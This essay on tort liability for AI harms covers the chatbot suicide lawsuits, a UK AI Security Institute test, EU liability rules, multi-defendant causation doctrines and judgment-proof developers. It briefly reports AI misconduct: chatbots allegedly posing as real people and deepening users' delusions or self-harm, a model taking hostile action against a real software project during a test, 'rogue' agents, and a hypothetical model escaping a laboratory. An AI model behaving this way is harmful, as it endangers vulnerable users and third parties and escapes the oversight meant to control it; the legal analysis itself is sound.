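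A developer could also argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model. If a court accepted this, p₀ would be the chance of success with the next best tool, which would rise as other models caught up. Evidence about the particular attack can outweigh such averages, for example a log showing that the attacker had been stuck for weeks until the model found the mistake.

### The chatbot lawsuits

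Lawsuits by families who blame chatbots for deaths have been the first real test of these questions. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the complaint alleged that the app had passed itself off to him as a real person and even a lover.

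In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let much of Garcia's case go ahead. She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. A judge at that stage has to assume the plaintiff's facts are true, so Conway accepted Garcia's account of causation without testing it. She also let Garcia pursue a claim against Google as the maker of a component. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* analyses that ruling.

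Garcia's case never reached a jury. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, as ABC 17 News reported. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The terms were not public when the settlement was announced. Private terms weaken a settlement's deterrent effect because other developers cannot see how much the defendants paid.

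The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI could have blocked their son's conversations about self-harm, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

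OpenAI relies on the same conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. In effect, OpenAI is arguing that p₀ was high. Experts could replay the conversations on a safer version to see what it would have answered, but nobody can test how Adam would have responded to those answers. OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use.

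Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. According to Tech Justice Law Project, which helped file them, some came from families of people who had died by suicide, and others from survivors who said ChatGPT had caused delusions that led to debt or involuntary commitment. In February 2026 a California court grouped these suits with Raine and four others as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs all blame GPT-4o, so nobody has to work out which model was involved.

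By December the group had grown to 33 suits, including one from the Habib family. Chat records can be very precise. Mathias's father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. But the cases are still in their early stages, and the court has yet to decide whether the chatbot caused any of the deaths. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the families would lose their strict liability claims and have to prove negligence. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers expect many more suits and that the litigation could last for years.

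Other suits more closely resemble a catastrophe because the victims had not used the chatbot. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families filed seven suits alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but had not told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). If that is right, the account records would show both who used the model and what the developer knew. But tracing the harm to a developer may not be enough to make it liable. In a separate suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

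States have avoided part of the causation problem by suing under consumer-protection law. In June 2026, Florida filed a ten-count suit against OpenAI that also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable (Tech Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*, 2026). In September, it asked a judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models until the company added safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). The case was still pending in October, when eight other states filed similar suits.

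*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge in those eight suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state can usually win penalties for such claims by showing that a company misled consumers, without proving that a conversation caused a particular death. The suits also cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving "rogue" agents, and Iowa has brought a separate claim over how the company tests agents. But penalties for misleading consumers need not depend on the harm, so they do not give a developer the incentive that full damages would.

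### Did the companies change their products?

Both companies changed their products before any court ordered them to pay damages. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. It later let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if a teenager seems to be in distress, as Metz reported for Bloomberg. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

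This is evidence that lawsuits can make AI developers more careful. The companies also faced bad publicity and pressure from politicians, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from liability. The changes may not have gone far enough. The Habib family is suing over conversations in March and April 2026, months after OpenAI announced its new controls, and alleges that ChatGPT neither ended them nor alerted emergency services.

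The harms in the chatbot cases are also unusually easy to trace, because the victims or attackers had accounts, the developer ran the model, and records of the conversations survived. A hacker who ran a modified open-weight model would leave far less evidence, so the model's developer would have less reason to fear a lawsuit.

### An incident where the tester held the records

Tracing is much easier when someone other than the developer has full records. In July 2026, an Anthropic model took hostile action against a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute says no harm resulted. Because it had set up the test, it knew which model and version had acted and under what instructions. An outsider who saw only the activity on the project might not have known that an AI model was behind it.

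The institute could also replay the scenario and change one fact at a time. Such experiments can show what affects a model's behaviour, which a bereaved family cannot determine from a chat log. But they do not settle who is at fault. The institute had run the test with internet access on and certain safeguards off, so a court might have blamed it as well as the developer.

### The new European rules

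The EU has tried to help victims who do not hold the records. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product even when users access it over the internet, which settles in the EU the question that OpenAI is disputing in California.

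The claimant must still prove a defect, the damage and a causal link, but the directive makes each easier to prove. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

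Another presumption, the most important one for AI, applies when the technology is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant shows that they are likely. For example, a patient harmed by an AI system's dosage advice might not have to explain how the neural network produced it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

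Under the directive, liability can extend beyond the original developer to importers, component makers, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control. The last group could include a firm that retrains an open-weight model and sells the result. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and lawyers may well argue over whether a large company's free release of a model counts as commercial.

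The directive's limits matter more for catastrophes. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. An injured patient might have a claim after an attack on a power grid, but a factory that lost a month's production would not. The directive would probably not cover a model that escaped from an American laboratory before its release. And because disclosure orders apply to a defendant, a victim who does not know which model was involved cannot use one to find out.

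A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps by making negligence claims easier under national law. Companies as well as individuals can bring such claims, which can cover a wider range of losses. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Commission abandoned it in early 2025.

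Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, even to someone who had not yet sued. If a claimant proved that a company had been careless in a relevant way, a court could also have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, so the proposal would not have helped much with the dispute in Raine. Its loss matters more to businesses and to people who need evidence before they can decide whom to sue.

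### Safety documentation as evidence

Disclosure orders can only produce records that exist. Kierans and colleagues therefore argue that developers should document how they manage risks from the earliest stages of development, including for models they use only internally. At present, outsiders often cannot check a developer's safety claims or establish who should be liable when harm occurs.

They argue that such documentation would carry weight in an American court even without new legislation. Courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not merely by what was customary. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care by not equipping it with a working radio receiver, although most tugs lacked one. A receiver would have cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same logic, a court could use a voluntary standard, such as the AI Risk Management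 Framework from the US standards agency NIST, to judge a developer that ignored it.

Other industries offer some support for record-keeping. Aviation standards require engineers to keep records that make each stage of a software system's development traceable, so auditors can check it. Decker and Rauhut's study of the nuclear industry, which drew on judges, lawyers and insurers, found that good documentation can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. Careful companies therefore have a self-interested reason to keep records.

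A careless developer has an incentive not to document risks, because a memo that warns of a danger could become a plaintiff's best evidence, as the flagged account might in the Tumbler Ridge cases. Voluntary documentation is therefore likely to be weakest where courts need it most, which is a good argument for making it compulsory.

Test results and risk assessments help show whether a developer was careful, but they don't show which model was used in an attack. To identify the model, developers would also need to keep a copy of each version and logs of its use for long enough to cover a slow investigation. Keeping logs that long would reduce users' privacy, since people tell chatbots about their health and private lives. It would also do little to help trace an open-weight model run on a private computer, because the developer has no logs of that use.

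## Who is responsible when many actors contributed?

A court may know exactly which AI model was involved in a disaster and still have to decide who should pay. One company may have trained the model, another adapted it and a third deployed it before a criminal misused it. In other cases, nobody can tell which of several companies' models an attacker used, or the harm builds up over years from the conduct of a whole industry. These are forms of *diffuse causation*, in which many actors together produce a harm and no single one is clearly the cause. Courts have rules for some of these situations, but they developed them in cases about hunters, drug makers and asbestos companies.

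### Companies in a supply chain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility for an AI system. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a longer chain, in which one company supplies the training data, a second trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth deploys it and a user then causes harm. Proving how much each contributed would be difficult.

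If the injury is indivisible, joint and several liability can make even a defendant that was barely at fault pay all of the damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim was 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor defendant 98%. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. Under *several liability*, where each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, the rich defendant would owe $1,000.

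As a compromise, many American states apply joint liability only to a defendant with at least 50% or 51% of the fault. Under this rule, a developer found 30% at fault would owe 30% of the damages, and if the deployer couldn't pay the rest, the victim would usually not receive it.

Juries decide these percentages, and the presence of an AI system may distort them. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, such as the deletion of a company's data. About 36% put some of the blame on the AI system itself, which cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person. The researchers then told the participants to divide the fault among people and companies only. One participant had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but then assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer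 and 45% to the user. Removing the deployer's own system from the list thus reduced the deployer's share. In about a quarter of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received more than a proportional part of the AI's share. The participants decided alone and online, so a real jury that heard evidence and discussed it might do better.

Before a jury can divide the fault, a court has to decide whether the original developer could be at fault at all. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan considers a case in which a university carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient then receives the wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay unless the developer had some reason to suspect the university of carelessness. Courts have been similarly reluctant to hold the maker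 of a sound component strictly liable for a defective product that another company built with it, partly because the maker could not insure against every possible use. Such insurance would probably be even harder for the developer of a general-purpose AI model, which has far more possible uses than a valve or a pump.

For catastrophes, the ARCH Act would instead make every frontier developer in the chain jointly liable. Existing law is unsettled. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often guide American judges, has a project called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Mark Geistfeld, one of the project's leaders, lists responsibility along the supply chain among the hard questions.

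### Contracts that push responsibility downstream

Companies can also decide among themselves who will pay. In an *indemnity*, one company promises to cover another's liability. The ARCH Act would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer, although the Future of Life Institute's summary gives no examples of such contracts. Nguyen and colleagues are less worried, because developers and deployers are usually both corporations and can negotiate over the risk. Having the deployer indemnify the developer can make sense if the deployer has more control over the danger, as when a hospital decides whether a doctor checks the AI's advice.

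A deployer's promise to indemnify the developer does not bind the victim, who never signed it. The victim can still sue the developer, which can then recover from the deployer only as much as the deployer can pay. If a startup with $20 million in assets has indemnified a developer that owes $5 million for an accident, the startup covers the whole sum, and the developer has less reason to make its model safer. If the developer owes $10 billion, the startup can repay at most 0.2% of it. Indemnities from small firms therefore weaken the incentive to prevent ordinary accidents much more than the incentive to prevent catastrophes. An indemnity from a large bank or cloud company could weaken both.

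### A criminal user

If a terrorist uses a model to build a weapon, the developer will argue that the terrorist caused the harm. That argument concerns proximate cause, the rule that a defendant is not liable if its conduct is too remotely connected to the harm. Most American courts will hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's crime if the crime was reasonably foreseeable, according to the RAND primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024).

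Foreseeability is a flexible standard. Leading developers discuss misuse publicly and take precautions against it, which would help a plaintiff show that they foresaw it. But a developer could reply that nobody had carried out such an attack with AI before. Some courts impose liability only if the crime was especially foreseeable, and others may refuse to impose it even then. The RAND primer says that states could split on the issue, as they have on guns. If an attack hurt people across the country, a developer might therefore owe damages in some states but not others.

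Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes what happened. It is easy to foresee that somebody will use an AI agent to attack a water company, but hard to foresee exactly how the agent will disable the pumps. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that when an autonomous agent injures someone, courts should ask whether the broad category of harm was foreseeable. Abungu reasons that developers choose to build systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, so that unpredictability should not excuse them from liability. Weil makes a similar argument about proximate cause.

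A case about anthrax may be the most useful precedent for harm done with a stolen model. After a letter containing anthrax killed a Florida man in 2001, his widow sued the federal government, alleging that the anthrax had come from a poorly secured army laboratory. Florida's Supreme Court recognised in 2008 that a laboratory holding such material has a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. Ramakrishnan reasons that a developer could likewise be liable in negligence if it protected a model badly and a thief used it to kill people. Product liability would not apply, because the developer had not sold or distributed the model.

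Strict liability for misuse faces more resistance. Courts apply it to people who use explosives but have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things such as guns. They also tend to reserve it for uncommon activities, so the case for it will weaken as more companies build models with dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan adds that a general rule would go too far, because a developer whose model taught a student programming would have to pay if the student used those skills to rob a crypto wallet. A legislature could limit strict liability to especially dangerous capabilities, as Weil favours, but it would have to decide whether these include finding flaws in software, which defenders need to do as much as attackers.

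Under negligence, the victim must show that the developer's carelessness, and not merely its model, caused the harm. If the developer skipped a round of testing, for example, the victim would have to prove that the test would have prevented the attack. Courts have often eased this burden. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In a 1998 case about a drug overdose, Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs with strong evidence of an AI developer's carelessness could expect similar leniency. That would raise q even if forensics didn't improve, but only when the victim knew which developer to sue.

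### Several models that could have helped

Investigators may establish that an attacker used a frontier model but not which developer's. Courts faced a similar problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and pellets from one of the guns hit him in the eye. Each hunter was 50% likely to have fired the shot, just short of the proof the victim needed. California's Supreme Court held each hunter jointly liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he had not caused it. Most courts now accept this rule, called *alternative liability*, on similar facts (Geistfeld, 2006, *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability*). Geistfeld interprets the rule as allowing the victim to prove causation against the hunters as a group.

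An AI case might not fit the rule. It applied to the hunters because both had been careless, but some of the developers might have taken reasonable care. The rule also requires the culprit to be one of the defendants. If the attacker might instead have used a foreign open-weight model whose developer is not being sued, the victim cannot prove that any defendant was responsible.

*Market-share liability* extends the idea to larger groups. From 1947, drug companies sold a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages, and some of the daughters of women who took it later developed cancer. Hundreds of companies had made chemically identical versions of the drug, so most daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken (Page, 2019, *Write This Down*). In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a victim sue a group of manufacturers that together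 had a substantial share of the market. The court later clarified that each manufacturer owes only its own share, so a company with 10% of sales pays 10% of the damages.

Courts have split roughly evenly over whether to allow market share liability even for DES, and they have rarely extended it to other products. Reed Smith's *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*, a state-by-state survey from a law firm that defends manufacturers, lists many rejections. Georgia bans it by statute. Wisconsin allows it only for chemically and physically identical products, and only if the victim sues companies with at least 80% of the market. In June 2026 a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to apply it to ultra-processed foods because the products were too different. The main exception since 2010 is New Hampshire's suit against Exxon over a petrol additive that had polluted groundwater. The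 jury set the damages at about $816 million and Exxon's market share at about 29%, so Exxon owed $236 million.

According to *Beyond Market Share Liability*, courts require identical products because market share is otherwise a poor measure of risk, and most products fail this test. AI models would fail it badly, because their safeguards differ and criminals can choose among them. Suppose four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market, and would-be attackers pick models in proportion to market share. If all four models are equally helpful to attackers, the smallest developer's model will be used in 10% of successful attacks. If that model complies with dangerous requests ten times as often as the others, it will be used in 100 of every 190 successful attacks, or about 53%, but market-share liability would still make its developer pay only 10% of the damages.

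*Proportional liability* would charge each developer according to the probability that it caused the harm, which is 53% for the careless one here. It could also help victims who fall short of the usual 50% threshold. If there is a one-in-three chance that the harm would not have happened without a model, they would collect a third of their losses instead of nothing. Over many attacks, the developer's payments would match the extra harm its model caused. Some courts do something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery, but they seldom do it in other kinds of cases.

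Somebody would have to estimate the probability that each developer's model was used. One proposal for guns is to divide responsibility for the shootings that police can't trace to a manufacturer based on the ones they can. For AI, this method would be biased against developers that host their own models and keep logs, because attacks with open-weight models would mostly be missing from the sample of traced attacks.

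### Four developers and a $10 billion harm

Suppose a model from one of the same four developers caused $10 billion of harm, and nobody can tell whose model it was. Call the developers A, B, C and D, from largest to smallest. The table shows who ends up paying under each rule, first if all four are solvent and then if C and D can pay nothing.

| Developer and market share | Market-share liability, all solvent | Market-share liability, C and D insolvent | Joint liability, all solvent | Joint liability, C and D insolvent |
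|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (40%) | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $5.7 billion |
| B (30%) | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | $4.3 billion |
| C (20%) | $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion | $0 |
| D (10%) | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion | $0 |
| Left unpaid | $0 | $3 billion | $0 | $3 billion less the $3 billion that A and B cover: $0 |

Under joint liability, the victims could collect the whole $10 billion from A, which would then seek repayment from the others. The table assumes that the court divides the final bill by market share. If C and D are insolvent, A and B split the missing $3 billion four to three. American courts and statutes usually divide an insolvent party's share this way, as Nguyen and colleagues show. In one case, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault bore 20% and 80% of the bill.

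Joint liability therefore fully compensates the victims in this example, whereas market-share liability leaves them $3 billion short. But joint liability helps only while the solvent companies have money left after paying their own shares. If the harm were $1 trillion and A and B had $150 billion each, their market shares of the harm would be $400 billion and $300 billion, so the victims would collect $300 billion under either rule. With these assets, joint liability adds nothing once the harm reaches $500 billion.

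Both rules also give the developers too little incentive to prevent harm. If A prevents an accident that its own model would have caused, it saves only its share of the damages, which is 40% under market-share liability. A would reject a $5 million precaution that would prevent $10 million of expected harm, because the precaution would save it only $4 million. With C and D insolvent, joint liability raises A's share to 57%, so A would take this precaution but still reject some others worth taking. Proportional liability does better if a court can measure each model's real risk, because A's share then falls as its model gets safer.

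Joint liability also leads victims to sue the richest company. They would sue A even if D's model were the most likely cause, because D has no money. A would then pay for more harm than its own models caused. This would not make A too careful with those models, because preventing an accident never saves A more than the harm avoided. But it could lead A to drop useful products or leave the market, and its customers might move to companies like D that expect to pay nothing.

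In a supply chain, the threat of paying for harm caused by others can encourage a developer to refuse to supply careless deployers or require them to carry insurance. But a developer can't control its rivals in these ways. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrower rule, imposing joint liability only on those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would at least protect careful companies from paying for careless ones.

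### Guns, opioids and the climate

American gun suits show how far the law can protect a company whose products criminals misuse. New York's highest court ruled in 2001 that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, and it rejected market-share liability because guns are not identical. In 2005 Congress barred most suits against gun makers and dealers over criminal misuse. Some families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School avoided the ban by arguing that Remington had marketed its rifle unlawfully, and they settled for $73 million in 2022. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that gun makers had helped traffickers to arm drug cartels.

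Opioid makers and distributors have paid far more, even though most of the deaths also depended on the actions of doctors, patients and drug dealers. According to Reed Smith's survey, the federal court handling the opioid litigation refused to apply market-share liability under Ohio law. Yet in 2022 the three largest American drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson finalised settlements worth up to $26 billion, and the industry's total has since passed $50 billion. One reason is that the distributors had records of enormous shipments to small towns and a legal duty to report suspicious orders. States and cities could also sue over their own costs, so they did not have to prove whose pills had killed each person.

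The opioid suits were still a slow and uncertain deterrent. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, and the big settlements came 25 years after OxyContin went on sale.

Responsibility is harder to assign in climate suits, because millions of companies and consumers contribute to the same harm. In 2009 a federal court dismissed a suit by the Alaskan village of Kivalina against energy companies, partly because the village could not trace the erosion of its coast to their emissions. In Germany, a Peruvian farmer asked the power company RWE to pay about 0.47% of the cost of protecting his home from a glacial flood, to match its estimated share of historical emissions. The court rejected his claim in 2025 because the danger to his house was too small, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for its share.

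A developer that hosts its own model is more like an opioid distributor than a gun maker, because it can see suspicious use. The Tumbler Ridge families, for example, claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account. The developer of an open-weight model sees little of how the model is used after release. Ramakrishnan points out that this makes it harder for victims to prove which model an attacker used, which gives developers a perverse reason to choose the riskier form of release. A negligence rule partly offsets this incentive, because a court could treat the decision to release the model openly as careless.

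### Races between developers

Some harms do not come from a single accident or model. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that lawsuits cannot realistically address structural harms or harms with long, weak chains of causation. For instance, AI-generated misinformation that affects an election is unlikely to lead to a successful claim. Lawsuits also could not hold a developer responsible for setting off a race through its publications or open releases, as in Weil's example of Meta and OpenAI.

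Each company in such a race makes its own decision, and publishing research or releasing a better product is normally lawful and often useful. Nobody could confidently estimate how much one publication raised the chance of a disaster at another company two years later, so courts would have no basis for dividing liability, even under a proportional rule. Advocates of broader liability accept a limit here too. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which would treat frontier models as products, excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote for a reasonable factfinder to call it a proximate cause.

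*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* points to the American Superfund law as a model for sharing costs among many contributors. Under that law, a company that sent waste to a polluted site can owe the entire clean-up cost unless it proves that its part of the damage is separate. This might suit an AI supply chain, where a court can list the companies involved, but it would not suit an AI race, which has no equivalent of a polluted site, a list of who dumped what, or a clean-up bill.

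Liability still reaches the company that rushes out an unsafe model. If that company expected to pay for all the harm from a disaster, it would have a strong reason to slow down, however fast its rivals were moving. But it may expect to pay only a small share. Suppose it bears 4.5% of a $1 trillion harm, as in the earlier example, and rushing adds one percentage point to the chance of that harm. Its expected damages then rise by $450 million, which would not deter it if releasing first were worth $1 billion.

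## Why does a company that cannot pay take less care?

A developer that expects its victims to win every lawsuit can still have too little reason to be careful, because it cannot lose more than it has. Economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it has too few reachable assets to pay the damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) uses the term for anyone who could not pay the full damages, including those who could pay part of them. A developer with $100 billion is judgment-proof against a $1 trillion disaster, but not against a $1 billion one.

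### A precaution that the company declines

If courts trace every accident to the right company (q = 1), the socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, while a company with assets A minimises x + p(x)min(h, A). Each sum is lowest when the last dollar of care reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. If −p′(x) is the fall in the accident probability from one more dollar of care, that point is −p′(x)h = 1 for society and −p′(x)A = 1 for a company with A below h. Each further dollar usually reduces the probability by less than the one before, so the company stops spending sooner. In Shavell's model, care under strict liability rises with assets, and a company with very few assets takes no care.

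For example, suppose that $0.6 billion a year of safety work would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The work would reduce society's expected harm by 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion a year. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can lose only $100 billion, so the work would save it only $0.5 billion a year. That is less than the work costs, so the developer would decline. The work would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $120 billion in assets ($0.6 billion / 0.005). If there were only a 30% chance of tracing the harm to the developer, it would need at least $400 billion ($120 billion / 0.3).

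The developer would still buy cheaper precautions. How far its care falls short depends on how quickly extra spending lowers the risk. If doubling the safety budget always halved the chance of disaster, the developer's best budget would rise with the square root of the amount it stood to lose. A developer with a tenth of the assets needed to pay for the harm would then spend about 32% of the right amount on safety, and a disaster would be about three times as likely as it would be with the right budget.

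Limited assets also encourage companies to start projects they should leave alone. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Similarly, if the developer above skips the safety work, its model does $10 billion of expected harm a year, but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion. It would run the model for a profit of $2 billion, even if nobody else gained anything.

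Shavell found that inability to pay weakens care less under negligence than under strict liability. The safety work halves the damages the developer expects to pay under strict liability, but it eliminates them under negligence because a careful developer owes nothing. If courts treat the $0.6 billion of work as reasonable care, the break-even falls to $60 billion.

| Developer's assets | Yearly saving from the safety work, strict liability | Yearly saving, negligence |
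|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion: declines | $0.5 billion: declines |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion: declines | $1 billion: does the work |
| $150 billion | $0.75 billion: does the work | $1.5 billion: does the work |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion: does the work | $10 billion: does the work |

This result is awkward for the ARCH Act, which would make liability strict for the harms that developers are least able to pay for. But courts can create the stronger incentive only if they know that the safety work was worth doing and hold a careless developer liable for every disaster, including the half that would have happened even with the work. If victims had to prove that the missing work would have saved them, they could win at most about half the time, and the break-even would return to $120 billion.

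### When limited assets matter less

Shavell's model treats care as effort that does not reduce a company's assets. But most safety work costs money, and victims cannot collect money a company has already spent. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that a company facing bankruptcy may therefore take either too much care or too little.

*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) gives a simple version of the argument. A company with assets A that spends x on care has only A − x left to lose in an accident, which happens with probability p(x). It therefore minimises x + p(x)(A − x), and spends on care until −p′(x)(A − x) = 1 − p(x). An extra dollar of care costs the company only 1 − p(x) dollars, because with probability p(x) the dollar would have gone to victims anyway. The company's limited assets thus subsidise care at a rate equal to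 the chance of an accident.

If the chance of disaster is 50%, the company in effect gets its precautions at half price, which could make up for a large shortage of assets. For a rare disaster, the discount almost disappears. In the example above, it lowers the break-even only from $120 billion to $119.4 billion. Even a developer that put the chance of disaster at 10% would get a discount of only 10%, while bearing a tenth of the harm.

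A more important exception is precautions that make an accident smaller rather than less likely, such as limiting how many computers an AI agent can reach. A company's level of care then partly determines whether it can pay for the harm. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, found that the company takes either the best level of care, x*, or none. If the chance of an accident is fixed at p, and h(x*) is the harm an accident causes at that level of care, the company takes care only when its assets are at least h(x*) + x*/p.

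Suppose a developer can't change the 1% yearly chance of an accident, but can spend $0.2 billion a year on containment that would reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $50 billion. A developer with $100 billion would buy the containment, because it would cut the damages it expects to pay from $1 billion a year to $0.5 billion. So would any developer with more than $50 billion + $0.2 billion / 0.01 = $70 billion. If containment reduced the harm only to $200 billion, it would still lower the expected harm to society by $8 billion a year. But the developer with $100 billion would spend nothing on it, because an accident would take everything it has either way.

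Many developers can reduce both the size and the likelihood of an accident. A developer that gives up on limiting the size has more to lose from each accident, so it may spend more on prevention than it would otherwise need to. Liability is therefore most useful where some affordable measure would shrink a disaster to a size the developer can pay for.

### Shareholders and managers

The model treats a company as one person who owns everything at stake. A real company has shareholders, who can usually lose only the value of their shares. Under this *limited liability*, a billionaire investor's other wealth adds nothing to A. Courts occasionally hold shareholders liable anyway, which lawyers call *piercing the corporate veil*. Shavell lists this among the remedies for judgment-proof companies. Holding shareholders liable reduces risk to the extent that the shareholder, often a parent company,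 has assets to lose and can control what the company does.

Shareholders can also lose more than victims collect. A company's shares are worth what investors expect it to earn, and a disaster could destroy much of that value without any of it going to victims. Suppose the developer with $100 billion in reachable assets is worth $500 billion to its shareholders, and a disaster would destroy all of that value. The safety work would then save shareholders $2.5 billion a year, so they would want it done. Part of the loss would occur even if nobody sued, because customers would leave and governments would impose new regulation.

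A company's wish to survive makes it more careful only if it expects to survive without a disaster. A start-up that will run out of cash unless it releases its model next month has little more to lose from a disaster than from a delay. Trout lists the effects of financial distress and judgment-proofness as separate distortions, and the two can reinforce each other.

Managers may be more or less cautious than shareholders. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company may be more cautious, because he or she cannot spread the risk as an outside investor can. But a manager whose bonus depends on this year's growth may accept a 1% yearly risk because there is a 95% chance that the harm won't happen in the next five years, and by then someone else may be in charge.

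Personal penalties can change that calculation. Shavell notes that people willing to risk their assets may behave differently if they could go to prison, although imprisonment is also costly for society. Personal damages, such as those Florida is seeking from Sam Altman, could also matter. No executive could pay for a $1 trillion disaster, but most would hate to lose their own fortune. For either penalty to work, a court must still connect the harm to the decisions of the person being penalized.

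### What happened in other industries

A company can also shrink A on purpose. It can pay out its profits, pledge its assets to lenders who rank ahead of victims, or move dangerous work to a separate firm that owns very little. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied the last tactic in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. Workplace chemicals can take decades to cause disease, so a small firm may have closed before its workers fall ill and sue. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s to more small corporations entering risky sectors.

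That evidence is only suggestive. Dangerous industries differ from safe ones in many ways, and higher liability costs can attract new firms through ordinary competition, even if every firm can pay its debts. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of American states, found that strict liability for polluters made toxic releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but there were not necessarily more of them.

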